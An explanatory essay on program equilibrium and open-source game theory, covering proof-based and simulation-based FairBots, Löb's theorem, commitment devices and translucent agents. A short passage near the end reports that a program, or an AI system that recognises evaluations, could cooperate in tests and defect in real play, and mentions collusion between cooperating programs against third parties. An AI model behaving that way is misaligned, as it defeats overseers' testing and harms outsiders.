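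CIMCIC would cooperate if it proved its own defection, which is a contradiction, whereas DIMCID defects if it proves its own defection, which is consistent. The mirror image of CIMCIC is DIMDID rather than DIMCID, and it stands for "defect if my defection implies defection from the opponent". CIMCIC cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Swapping cooperation and defection shows that DIMDID defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, which is how DIMCID was supposed to behave. However, since two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, the same swap shows that two DIMDIDs defect against each other.

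### What the proofs cost

Searching through every string is hopeless in practice. Critch and colleagues' code for generating strings uses Python's 100 printable characters, so there are 100ᵏ strings of length k. A budget of 50 characters, which is too short for any interesting proof, already means checking about 10¹⁰⁰ strings.

The order of the search can greatly affect how long it takes. Critch and colleagues note that if the first string on the list is the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both programs find it and cooperate in a fraction of a second. The theorem holds for any search order. A practical version would use the search methods of existing proof software. Whether two such programs could cooperate on an ordinary home computer is an open problem, though Critch and colleagues expect they could. A ready-made proof will help less when designers have more freedom to write their programs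 differently.

A better search order speeds up only searches that succeed. Against DefectBot, DUPOC has to check every string before it defects. A designer could let it stop as soon as it finds a proof that its opponent defects, since a sound system can't also prove the opposite. That wouldn't help against CUPOD, because the system has no proof that CUPOD defects and no proof within the budget that it cooperates. The next section covers programs that run their opponent, which can take much less computation.

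The theorem shows that two DUPOCs cooperate when k is large enough, but nobody knows how large k must be. Levine presents this as an open problem for mathematicians and asks how much longer the proof of Löb's conclusion can be than the proof of its assumption. A bound with explicit constants would let us calculate a proof budget that is enough for cooperation. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

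The version of the theorem that Critch and colleagues use assumes that if a proof has n symbols, the proof system can verify it with a second proof whose length is at most some constant times n. Duclaux and colleagues have since removed the need for this assumption. They prove for their own system that the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This much weaker bound is enough because the argument only has to check proofs that are very short compared with k, with lengths that grow roughly like a power of the logarithm of k.

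The new bound is far too loose to give a useful threshold. Even ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k reaches about 10³². The real threshold may be much lower, since the exponent 16 is only an upper bound. The proof checker Lean has verified the result. The full formalisation runs to about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents.

### An affidavit between institutions

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could cooperate in a similar way. Imagine two institutions that have each adopted a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will cooperate. Each sends representatives to inspect the other's rules, culture and staff. They then sign a "cooperative affidavit", with the inspection records attached, which argues roughly as follows:

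1. This document and its records are a self-fulfilling prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both institutions can read the document and see that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policies lead it to cooperate once it has concluded that the other will.
4. Both institutions will therefore cooperate.

The affidavit only triggers policies that are already in place. It isn't a contract, and it imposes no penalty on an institution that defects. Most of the effort goes into adopting the policies and showing the other side that they are real. Two institutions that behaved like DefectBot could sign the same text, but step 3 would be false, so signing wouldn't lead them to cooperate.

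Critch and colleagues also warn about institutions that resemble CUPOD and cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. As they learn more about each other, each may start to predict that the other will defect, and the prediction then comes true. An institution that expects to reveal its inner workings should therefore consider becoming more like DUPOC first.

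The affidavit follows the logic only loosely, because the whole argument refers to itself, while in the proof of Löb's theorem only a single sentence does. Critch and colleagues leave open whether the theorem could be proved with a proof that refers to itself as a whole. Such a proof couldn't simply contain a check of all its own lines, because the check would add more lines to check. The affidavit could instead be based on the account of trustworthy groups in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. It would then certify that the institutions are ready to cooperate, without first having to predict that they will.

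People also don't reason like proof systems. In a later post, *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, Critch writes that Löb's theorem "is not a theorem when applied to real-world humans and emotions". Its assumptions can hold for a group of people while its conclusion fails. Critch still thinks people sometimes reason in this pattern, even if they have never heard of the theorem. That makes the affidavit a plausible way to encourage cooperation, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it will work.

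A program also runs its code as written, while an institution's staff can read the affidavit, agree that the other side will cooperate, and still decide to defect for the payoff of 3. They may therefore abandon a policy that looked firm during the inspection.

DUPOC acts only on proofs of cooperation, but most real organisations would also act on convincing evidence of an imminent betrayal. For them, a document predicting mutual defection could be as self-fulfilling as the affidavit. The outcome might then depend on which prediction people took seriously first, much as Slepnev's one-player program returns 1 only because it looks for that proof first.

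Critch and colleagues show that the argument still holds with some randomness. They describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With a large budget and q = 0.9, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent. But each program still has a definite proof about the other's probabilities, unlike an inspector who has seen some of the records and is 90% sure of what they mean.

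Economists have studied self-fulfilling predictions for decades, for example in currency crises, where investors who expect a currency to fall sell it and so make it fall. Critch and colleagues quote Paul Krugman's warning that it is very hard to distinguish a crisis that need not have happened from one that reasonable worries made inevitable. Anyone who tested the affidavit would face the same difficulty, because two institutions that signed it and then cooperated might have cooperated anyway.

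## FairBots that simulate their opponent

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. The simplest program of this kind, called CopyBot here, runs the opponent on its own source code and copies the result:

```
def CopyBot(opponent_source):
    return opponent(CopyBot.source)
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and each time it only has to run one short program. But two CopyBots playing each other never finish. The first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on, so no run ever produces an answer to copy.

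In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld points out to Filan that this program works well if the players submit their programs in turn. If Row submits CopyBot first, Column can read it, see that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0, and submit CooperateBot. The loop occurs only when both players submit programs that wait for each other's output.

### Cooperating outright one time in a hundred

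The solution in Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, is to cooperate now and then without running the opponent at all. The **ε-grounded FairBot** does this with a small probability ε:

```
def EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return opponent(EpsilonGroundedFairBot.source)
```

Suppose two of these programs meet and ε = 0.01. Row's program has a 1% chance of returning C immediately. Otherwise it runs Column's program, which has the same 1% chance, and so on. The chance that this chain of simulations continues beyond n runs is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% for 100 runs and 0.7% for 500. This chance approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1.

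Let N be the average number of runs in a chain. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same average length. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε, or 100 runs when ε = 0.01. Column's program goes through a separate chain, so the whole game takes about 200 runs.

Every chain ends with a program that returns C, and every program above it copies that C, so the two programs always cooperate even though each has only a 1% chance of cooperating outright. If each instead had a 1% chance of defecting outright, they would always defect. The choice of starting move matters here just as it does for DUPOC and CUPOD.

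Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε for both to cooperate. An ε-grounded FairBot and a CopyBot cooperate, but their chains of simulations are about twice as long as those of two ε-grounded FairBots because only every second run can end them.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest simulation in the chain corresponds to the first round, and the real game corresponds to the last. Other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move can become programs in the same way.

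### What the one per cent costs

In this game, a player gains 3 if the other player cooperates and pays 1 to cooperate. Suppose an opponent cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot with probability c. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the opponent's expected payoff is

3[ε + (1 − ε)c] − c = 3ε + c(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff increases with c, its probability of cooperating, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it a payoff of 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium. With ε = 0.01, the opponent gets 0.03 by always defecting and about 1.02 by cooperating half the time. At ε = 2/3, the opponent gets 2 whatever the value of c, and above 2/3 it does best by always defecting.

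The limit of 2/3 agrees with the earlier condition that q − r must exceed 1/3. The FairBot always cooperates with a cooperator, so q = 1, and it cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so r = ε.

The FairBot's owner expects an average payoff of 3c − [ε + (1 − ε)c], or c(2 + ε) − ε. Against DefectBot this is −ε, because the owner gets −1 in a fraction ε of games and 0 in the rest. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, but the opponent's average payoff can exceed the owner's by at most 4ε, which is 0.04 in the example.

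A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer.

| ε | Average runs in a chain | FairBot's owner against DefectBot | DefectBot's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 10 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| **0.01** | 100 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| **0.001** | 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.003 |

One time in a hundred, this FairBot returns C whatever the opponent's code contains, as CooperateBot always does. This lets it reach an answer when it meets another simulator. In the other 99% of cases, it simulates its opponent and copies the result, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. Against DefectBot, the FairBot's owner loses 0.01 on average, while CooperateBot's owner loses 1 in every game.

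### CooperateBot at the bottom of a ladder

The ε-grounded FairBot always cooperates with CooperateBot, so both owners get 2. FairBot's owner could get 3 by submitting DefectBot instead, as with the proof-based FairBot. Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how much of a flaw this is, because a CooperateBot may be part of a larger strategy.

Suppose Column picks a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. If Row's program defects against CooperateBot, Row gains 1 when Column picked CooperateBot but loses 3 when Column picked the second program.

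If each program on the list is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before, defecting against any one of them gains 1 in some cases and loses 3 in 1 − ε times as many. Defecting therefore raises the expected payoff only if ε is above 2/3, the same threshold as before. The other programs Column might have submitted now protect Column's CooperateBot from defection.

Oesterheld would take this possibility seriously if the opponent's author knew the research on program games. If the author had thought about the game for only ten minutes, a CooperateBot would more likely be a mistake.

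### A simulator meets a prover

In 2022 Oesterheld showed that an ε-grounded FairBot and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. Let A be "the proof-based FairBot cooperates" and B be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | The proof-based FairBot's code |
| 2 | A → B | The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies A |
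| 3 | □B → B | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | B | Line 3 and Löb's theorem |

The proof-based FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, whether or not it runs its opponent. Line 2 is also true of CopyBot, so CopyBot cooperates with a proof-based FairBot. That match doesn't loop forever, because the proof-based FairBot reasons about CopyBot without running it.

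Peano arithmetic has no built-in notion of chance, so Oesterheld treats the random choices as a string of bits that the program receives as input. The program cooperates outright if the first n bits are all 0, which makes ε equal to 1/2ⁿ (about 0.008 for n = 7). The PA proof of line 2 only has to cover two cases, strings that start with n zeros and strings that don't.

CIMCIC also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. The implication it has to prove is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of the proof-based FairBot, so the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

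PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot, because this FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot and so fails PrudentBot's second check. With ε = 0.01, PrudentBot's owner gets 0.03 and the FairBot's owner gets −0.01. Oesterheld proposes requiring proof only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. Both programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.99 here.

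These results cover the programs' moves, not their running time. Against a proof-based FairBot, the simulator has to carry out its opponent's entire proof search in 99% of games.

### Two opponents are too many to simulate

With three players, a program might run both its opponents. Each run then starts an average of 2(1 − ε) more runs, or 1.98 when ε = 0.01. The tenth level of simulation would contain over 900 runs on average.

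Let h be the probability that a program finishes. It finishes immediately with probability ε, and otherwise both of its simulations have to finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that h is at most the second when ε is below 1/2. With ε = 0.01, the program finishes about 1% of the time.

Running one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem and is sometimes enough. In one three-player version of the dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1, while each defector keeps 2. A player gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 if both others respond by defecting. Programs that copy a randomly chosen opponent can sustain cooperation in this game if ε is at most 1/3. They don't need to know who defected first, because defecting punishes everybody.

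Some games require a more precise punishment. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or keep 8, while player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. A player gains 5 by keeping the 8. If the other giver stops giving in response, the defector loses only 3, so player 1 must also take 3 from the defector to deter it. But if player 1's program runs only player 2's program and finds that it defects, it can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

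Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to make all the simulations stop at the same point. Each program receives a long string of random numbers between 0 and 1 and looks for the first one below ε. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the string starts 0.63, 0.27, 0.004. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the string that starts at 0.004. They find a number below 0.01 immediately and make their opening moves.
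2. It runs them all again on the string that starts at 0.27. They work out the opening moves for themselves and respond to them.
3. It now has a history of two imagined rounds, which it uses to choose its real move.

A simulated program can't determine how many numbers are missing from the start of its string, so it can't determine whether its move is real. The history also shows which player defected first. In the game with fines, this is enough to sustain cooperation if ε is below 1/6.

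These programs finish with probability 1, but they repeat many simulations. If at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, the average running time is infinite. Storing and reusing each result makes the average finite, and it then grows only polynomially as ε shrinks, as long as the rule for choosing a move is quick to compute.

### When the players imagine different games

If all the players' programs use the same random string, they simulate the same history. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that simulation can then sustain any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. Without a shared string, each program simulates a different history, and simulation can no longer sustain some of these payoffs.

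In one example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4, using private random numbers. The other two run simulations with their own random numbers, so each detects the defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. Both hire a lawyer in only 9/16 of games, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooperating yields only 10, so the equal split isn't an equilibrium. Without shared randomness, no program that learns about the others only by running them can sustain that split.

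This difficulty doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because each player's payoff is the sum of one amount that depends on their own move and another that depends on their opponent's. Average payoffs therefore depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on whether their moves coincide. The game with fines has the same property, so private random numbers are enough there too.

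Programs can sometimes do better by taking different roles. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending the money doubles it, and player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. In one equilibrium, player 2 submits a program that, much like CooperateBot, always returns $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times.

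Player 1 needs the second run because, with only one check, player 2 could return the money three-quarters of the time and average $2.25, compared with $2 for always returning it. With two checks, player 2 does best by always returning it. Player 1 has no reason to switch, because sending the money earns $4 and keeping it earns $3. Unconditional generosity is stable in this game because player 1 checks for it and can't gain by exploiting it.

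The players could create a shared random string by each putting a random number in their program and having the programs combine them. One player can't bias the result if the others choose their numbers at random. But a finite string allows only finitely many simulated rounds, and a program that detected the last round could safely defect in it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer hope that detecting the last round would take too much computation to be worthwhile.

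Filan worried about how much the players would have to agree on, since the world has many public sources of randomness and many ways to use them. Oesterheld replied that the programs still finish if the players choose slightly different values of ε, although they no longer correspond neatly to a repeated game. The programs also have to punish the use of private random numbers, even though a player might want them for an innocent purpose such as choosing a password.

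### Running the opponent or proving what it will do

The main practical argument for simulation is that it doesn't require understanding the opponent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, which a program can run even if nobody can prove anything about its output. If the network always cooperated, a simulator would cooperate too, but a proof-based FairBot would not.

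It is less clear which method is faster. Critch and colleagues report Oesterheld's argument that simulation takes less computation than proof. They reply that proof can be faster if the search starts with claims that resolve the loop of programs reasoning about each other. Filan found the simulators' long chain of simulations wasteful, since a proof using Löb's theorem takes a fixed amount of work while simulation takes longer as ε shrinks.

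Oesterheld largely agreed but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise two ε-grounded FairBots and return C without running the chain. Filan pointed out that such a compiler would be checking for certain kinds of proof. Duclaux and colleagues likewise call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a completed run is itself a proof of what the program does. They studied proof-based programs because naive simulators can run forever.

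The ε-grounded FairBot prevents only the loops that pass through its own code. If its opponent runs forever for some other reason, so does the simulation. A time limit would solve this but could cause new failures. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to a second and copies its move, or defects if time runs out. BudgetBot can defect against an ε-grounded FairBot when the chain of simulations is too long to finish in time. Proof-based programs have a similar problem when their proof budget is too small.

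The same post tries to avoid nested simulation and difficult proofs. Its first program runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. An exploiter can pass this test and still defect against the program by cooperating only with programs that ignore their opponent. The second program edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing every call that computes how the other program will play against it with C, and cooperates if the edited code can no longer defect. This works on the ε-grounded FairBot, whose code then returns C in every case. But the second program makes no such call, so two copies of it fail each other's test and both defect.

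For now, simulation works better for opponents that are quick to run but hard to analyse, and proof works better for opponents that are slow to run but have simple code. A large neural network that takes a long time to answer is hard to handle with either method.

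## What each side must know for a conditional commitment to bind

Every program so far, whether it searches for proofs or runs simulations, starts with a complete and accurate copy of its opponent's code. FairBot needs that copy to check that its opponent will cooperate. But FairBot also depends on what the other player knows, because someone who doesn't know FairBot's rule has no reason to satisfy it.

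### Who has to know what

Suppose Column has committed to FairBot. The outcome depends on whether FairBot can read Row's program and whether Row knows about FairBot.

| | Row knows about FairBot | Row doesn't know about FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **FairBot can read Row's program** | Row submits a program that cooperates, and each gets 2 | Row has to guess, and may defect, which leaves both with 0 |
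| **FairBot can't read Row's program** | FairBot defects, so Row defects, and both get 0 | FairBot defects, so Row gets 0 or −1 |

FairBot can't prove anything about a program it can't read, so it defects against every such program. If Row cooperates without letting FairBot verify this in advance, Row gets −1. CooperateBot's owner gets 2 against FairBot only because FairBot can read CooperateBot's code, so Row has a selfish reason to make its program readable.

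If Column's FairBot can read Row's program but Row doesn't know that Column is running FairBot, Column is still safe because FairBot is unexploitable, but Row has to guess what Column is running. If Row thinks there is a 20% chance of FairBot and an 80% chance of DefectBot, cooperating earns −0.4 on average and defecting earns 0. Row therefore defects, even though Column's program would have cooperated if Row had. For Row to cooperate, its estimate of the chance of FairBot would have to be above 1/3, as the section on CooperateBot showed.

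If Column submits FairBot first and in public, Row can read it and respond with CooperateBot, as with CopyBot. If both players submit at once, Row's program has to read Column's. If it can't, nothing Column submits can affect Row's move, so DefectBot earns Column more than any program that would cooperate. Column then defects, and so does Row. For a conditional commitment to bind when the players submit at the same time, each program must therefore be able to learn something about the other.

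### Showing one program and running another

FairBot's proof applies only to the code it reads. Suppose Row shows FairBot the code of CooperateBot and then runs DefectBot. FairBot proves that the code it was shown returns C, so it cooperates, and its owner gets −1. A sound proof system doesn't prevent this, because the proof is correct. Critch and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each agent carries a valid copy of its own source code and that each institution can see the other's true operating procedures.

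The code must also stay fixed once the other side has relied on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) uses the Foole to illustrate the problem. He is a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks it reasonable to break a promise once the other party has kept theirs. Claudia and Laura exchange promises, and Claudia must act first. With the payoffs used here, if Claudia cooperates, Laura gets 2 by keeping her promise and 3 by breaking it. If Claudia suspects that Laura thinks like the Foole, she won't cooperate, and both get 0. This can happen even if Claudia would never break a promise herself.

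The same entry describes Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers who must each decide whether to stay at their mortar or flee. A promise to stay isn't credible, so they need some way of chaining themselves to the mortars. Ullmann-Margalit thought moral norms, backed by sanctions, serve this purpose.

In a program game, submitting the program commits the player, because the player has no later decision to make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention if the player benefits from ignoring it. It suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can form irrevocable "action protocols". Levine lists contracts, treaties and audits as the devices people use to make commitments credible. An audit can show that an organisation follows its published procedure, while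 a contract can make it expensive to change the procedure afterwards.

### Commitments that respond to commitments

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general model of commitment devices, a term that covers lawyers, price advertisements and contracts as well as programs. A device determines its owner's move, which may depend on the other player's device.

Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. Suppose two shops both advertise, "We sell at $500, but will undercut any competitor's price by $50." If "price" means what the competitor actually charges, each shop must charge $50 less than the other, which is impossible. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by requiring each commitment device to respond to the other device, not to the move that device produces. In this example, "price" would have to mean the posted price. Both shops posted $500,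 so both sell at $450.

Rubinstein's rule breaks this requirement, because it responds to the opponent's move. FairBot meets it, because it responds to the opponent's code.

In 1971, Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote MIRROR) proposed a solution that uses levels, which Kalai and colleagues' later solution doesn't need. Players at the lowest level choose C or D, players one level up choose rules for responding to those moves, and so on. Two levels above the ordinary game, there is an equilibrium in which one player imitates the other, the other cooperates only with an imitator, and both get 2. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the solution doesn't specify which level the players should use or which of them should imitate.

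They apply their model to a divorce structured as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. Two flexible lawyers get their clients 2 each, and a client who switches gets at most 0. The flexible lawyer behaves much like CliqueBot, but recognising a type of lawyer is easier than matching a text exactly.

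Either spouse can also go without a lawyer. To keep commitment voluntary, the model requires that no opposing device can respond to the move this spouse has privately chosen. A spouse who cooperates without a lawyer gets −1 against a flexible lawyer, who can't tell this spouse from an aggressive one. CooperateBot differs from this spouse because its commitment is public.

### What the folk theorems allow

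A folk theorem shows that almost any payoffs can occur in equilibrium if they give each player at least as much as that player could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, that amount is 0. The name comes from repeated games, where many people knew such a result before anyone published it.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program equilibria in 2004. It covers all payoffs of this kind that the players can reach by randomising independently. Many of these payoffs are lopsided. Suppose Row's program always cooperates with Column's, Column's cooperates with Row's 40% of the time, and each defects if it reads any other text. Row then gets 0.2 on average and Column gets 2.6. Neither can gain by switching, because any other program would earn at most 0. Complete mutual knowledge therefore makes both an equal split and this lopsided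 outcome possible.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices. In one of their games, two players who fight get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0, and if neither fights, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each an average of 5. If they randomise independently, the best equal average is 3.125, when each fights with probability 5/8.

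To toss the coin without a referee, each device names a lottery and a number between 0 and 1. If both name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw an outcome. Neither player can bias the result if the other picks a number at random, as with the shared random strings described earlier. If the lotteries differ, each device plays a move that punishes the other player.

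This extension adds nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, where average payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates.

The players must still choose the same lottery. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and seller in an estate agent's office with a huge stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The buyer and seller are unlikely to pick the same contract unless they talk first, even though nothing they say is binding.

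*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends these results to players with private information, such as how much a sale is worth to them. A player's device can reveal that player's information on the condition that the other player's device meets some requirement. In some of the paper's examples, conditional disclosure lets the players reach an efficient outcome that they couldn't reach with unconditional disclosure alone.

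### How accurate a signal has to be

Players often have evidence about each other but no proof. Suppose Column's program receives a signal about whether Row's program will cooperate. The signal is correct with probability *a*, and Column's program cooperates only when the signal indicates cooperation. Column then cooperates with probability *q* = *a* if Row cooperates and *r* = 1 − *a* if Row defects. Row does better by cooperating if *q* − *r* exceeds 1/3, which means 2*a* − 1 > 1/3, or *a* > 2/3.

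| Accuracy of the signal | Row cooperates | Row defects |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| **66.7%** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **80%** | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| **95%** | 1.85 | 0.15 |

This is the same threshold as in Rapoport's argument that similar players should cooperate, but here Row's choice actually affects Column's, because changing Row's program changes the signal.

Let x be the probability that the signal makes a cooperator look like a defector, and y the probability that it makes a defector look like a cooperator. Row does better by cooperating when x + y < 2/3, so Row's choice depends only on the total. Column loses 1 by mistaking a defector for a cooperator but gains 1 by mistaking a cooperator for a defector. With x = 0.5 and y = 0, Row still does better by cooperating, getting 0.5 instead of 0, and Column gets 2.5. Column may therefore prefer a signal that sometimes mistakes cooperators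 for defectors.

If cooperators always look like cooperators, then x = 0 and y must be below 2/3, so a defector must give itself away more than a third of the time. Critch and colleagues discuss research by Joseph Halpern and others on "translucent" players, whose change of plan might show in this way, and consider translucency more realistic than complete transparency. But the results of this research assume that all players know that the others are rational, even in situations that never arise, and this may not be true of present-day institutions.

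### Gauthier's translucent people

Gauthier used a similar argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) to try to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. He called people translucent because they can't read each other's intentions perfectly but often predict each other well. He compared two dispositions. *Straightforward maximisers* do whatever benefits them most at the time, so they defect. *Constrained maximisers* cooperate with people they take to be constrained maximisers and defect on everyone else.

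Suppose a fraction g of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for another constrained maximiser with probability e. With the payoffs used here, the average payoffs are:

- Constrained maximiser: 2gm − (1 − g)e
- Straightforward maximiser: 3ge

The constrained maximiser does better when

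m/e > 1 + 1/(2g).

If m = 0.8 and e = 0.2, this holds when more than one person in six is a constrained maximiser. If e rises to 0.5, more than five in six must be. The disposition therefore benefits only people who can recognise one another reasonably well and are common enough to meet.

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides Gauthier's argument into two steps: acquiring the disposition is rational because it earns the highest payoff a person can realistically get, and acting on it is also rational once someone has it. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009) likewise describes Gauthier as concluding that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility.

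Many critics reject the second step. The disposition is valuable because other people respond to it, but once another person has recognised it and is about to cooperate, their response can no longer change, and defecting earns 3 instead of 2. Becoming someone who would cooperate was useful, but that doesn't obviously make it rational to cooperate at this point. FairBot's owner never faces this question, because the owner chooses only the program. So I think Gauthier's argument is more convincing as advice on designing agents than as an account of what people should do once others have trusted them.

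People can also pretend to be constrained. If straightforward maximisers learn to do this, e rises and the advantage disappears. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that evolution can't solve this problem by giving cooperators physical features that signal how they will behave, because a defector with the same features would profit from the trust those features attract.

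The same paper argues that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. This is true if transparency means that every player can always predict the other's move, whatever rules they follow. If one player predicts the other's move and matches it, while the other predicts the first's move and does the opposite, their predictions can't both be correct. Readable source code doesn't create this contradiction, because a program can have its opponent's complete code and still be unable to determine what the opponent will do. The paper proposes a consistent model of partial transparency that leads to conditional cooperation.

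### Judging an opponent by its similarity

A program can also decide whether to cooperate without direct information about its opponent's move. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study programs that receive only one number, a measure of how different the two programs are. One version of their Prisoner's Dilemma adds 1 to every payoff in the game used here.

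In the main example, each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the number they see is no higher than that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If Row submits 0.5 and Column submits 0.75, the distance is 0.25, so Row cooperates with probability 0.25 and Column with probability 0.5.

If both submit 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. If Row instead submits 0.9 to defect a little more often, the distance becomes 0.1. Row then cooperates when the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, and Column cooperates when it is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. Row gains 0.2 by cooperating less often but loses 0.3 because Column does too, so Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1.9. Column's cooperation falls half as much as Row's, which is more than the third required to make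 Row's change unprofitable.

Two thresholds of 1 are therefore in equilibrium. So are any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1, which lead to cooperation only some of the time, and any two thresholds of 0 or less, which lead to mutual defection. Under a natural measure of difference, a program that always cooperates can't be part of a cooperative equilibrium, for the same reason that CooperateBot can't. If the measure gives the same number for every pair of programs, only the equilibria of the original game remain.

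Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. Any reasonable payoffs that players can reach by randomising independently can arise in equilibrium under some measure of difference, even if the measure can only be 0 or 1. The measure has to be chosen to suit the desired outcome. Under more natural restrictions, the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma is unique and gives both players the same payoff, which rules out the unequal payoffs that full transparency allows.

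Finding a cooperative equilibrium is harder than proving that one exists. When two randomly initialized neural networks took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore first trained networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents. These networks then reached partly cooperative equilibria.

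*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) studies similarity between language models and defines an equilibrium for players with similarity b. When b = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In some of the paper's games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind once b exceeds 1/2 or 2/3. To be completely similar, two AI agents would need the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompts. But if b stays the same whatever a player decides, the old objection to Rapoport still applies. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid that objection because a player who submits a less cooperative program also becomes measurably less similar to the other player.

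### When defection leaves no trace

Suppose Row can replace a cooperating program with a defecting one that looks the same to Column's program. Column's program then makes the same move as before and Row gains 1, so no pair of programs in which Row cooperates can be an equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if such a substitute exists whatever program the player starts with, whatever information it receives and whichever move the player wants. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which players don't randomise over programs produce the same moves as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players therefore defect in these equilibria, however much else their programs learn about each other.

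If either player can defect undetected, cooperation fails. That player defects in equilibrium, and the other then does better by defecting too. This applies when only one program can read the other, and when a player can forge its code by showing one program and running another.

Testing a program without reading its code can leave the same gap. If Column only observes Row's program in a set of test cases, Row can write a program that cooperates in all of them and defects everywhere else. Tests therefore deter defection only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real game. The simulations with random strings in the previous section meet this condition. Duclaux and colleagues point out that AI systems that recognise evaluations raise the same problem.

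### Eight programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much information cooperation needs between these extremes. In their view, a designer might want to limit that information, since cooperation between two players can also be collusion against third parties.

Each player submits one of eight programs. Six have appeared already: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot and OBot. The other two, DBot and EBot, defect against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. DBot cooperates with all other programs, while EBot cooperates with them only if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with a certain simulating program.

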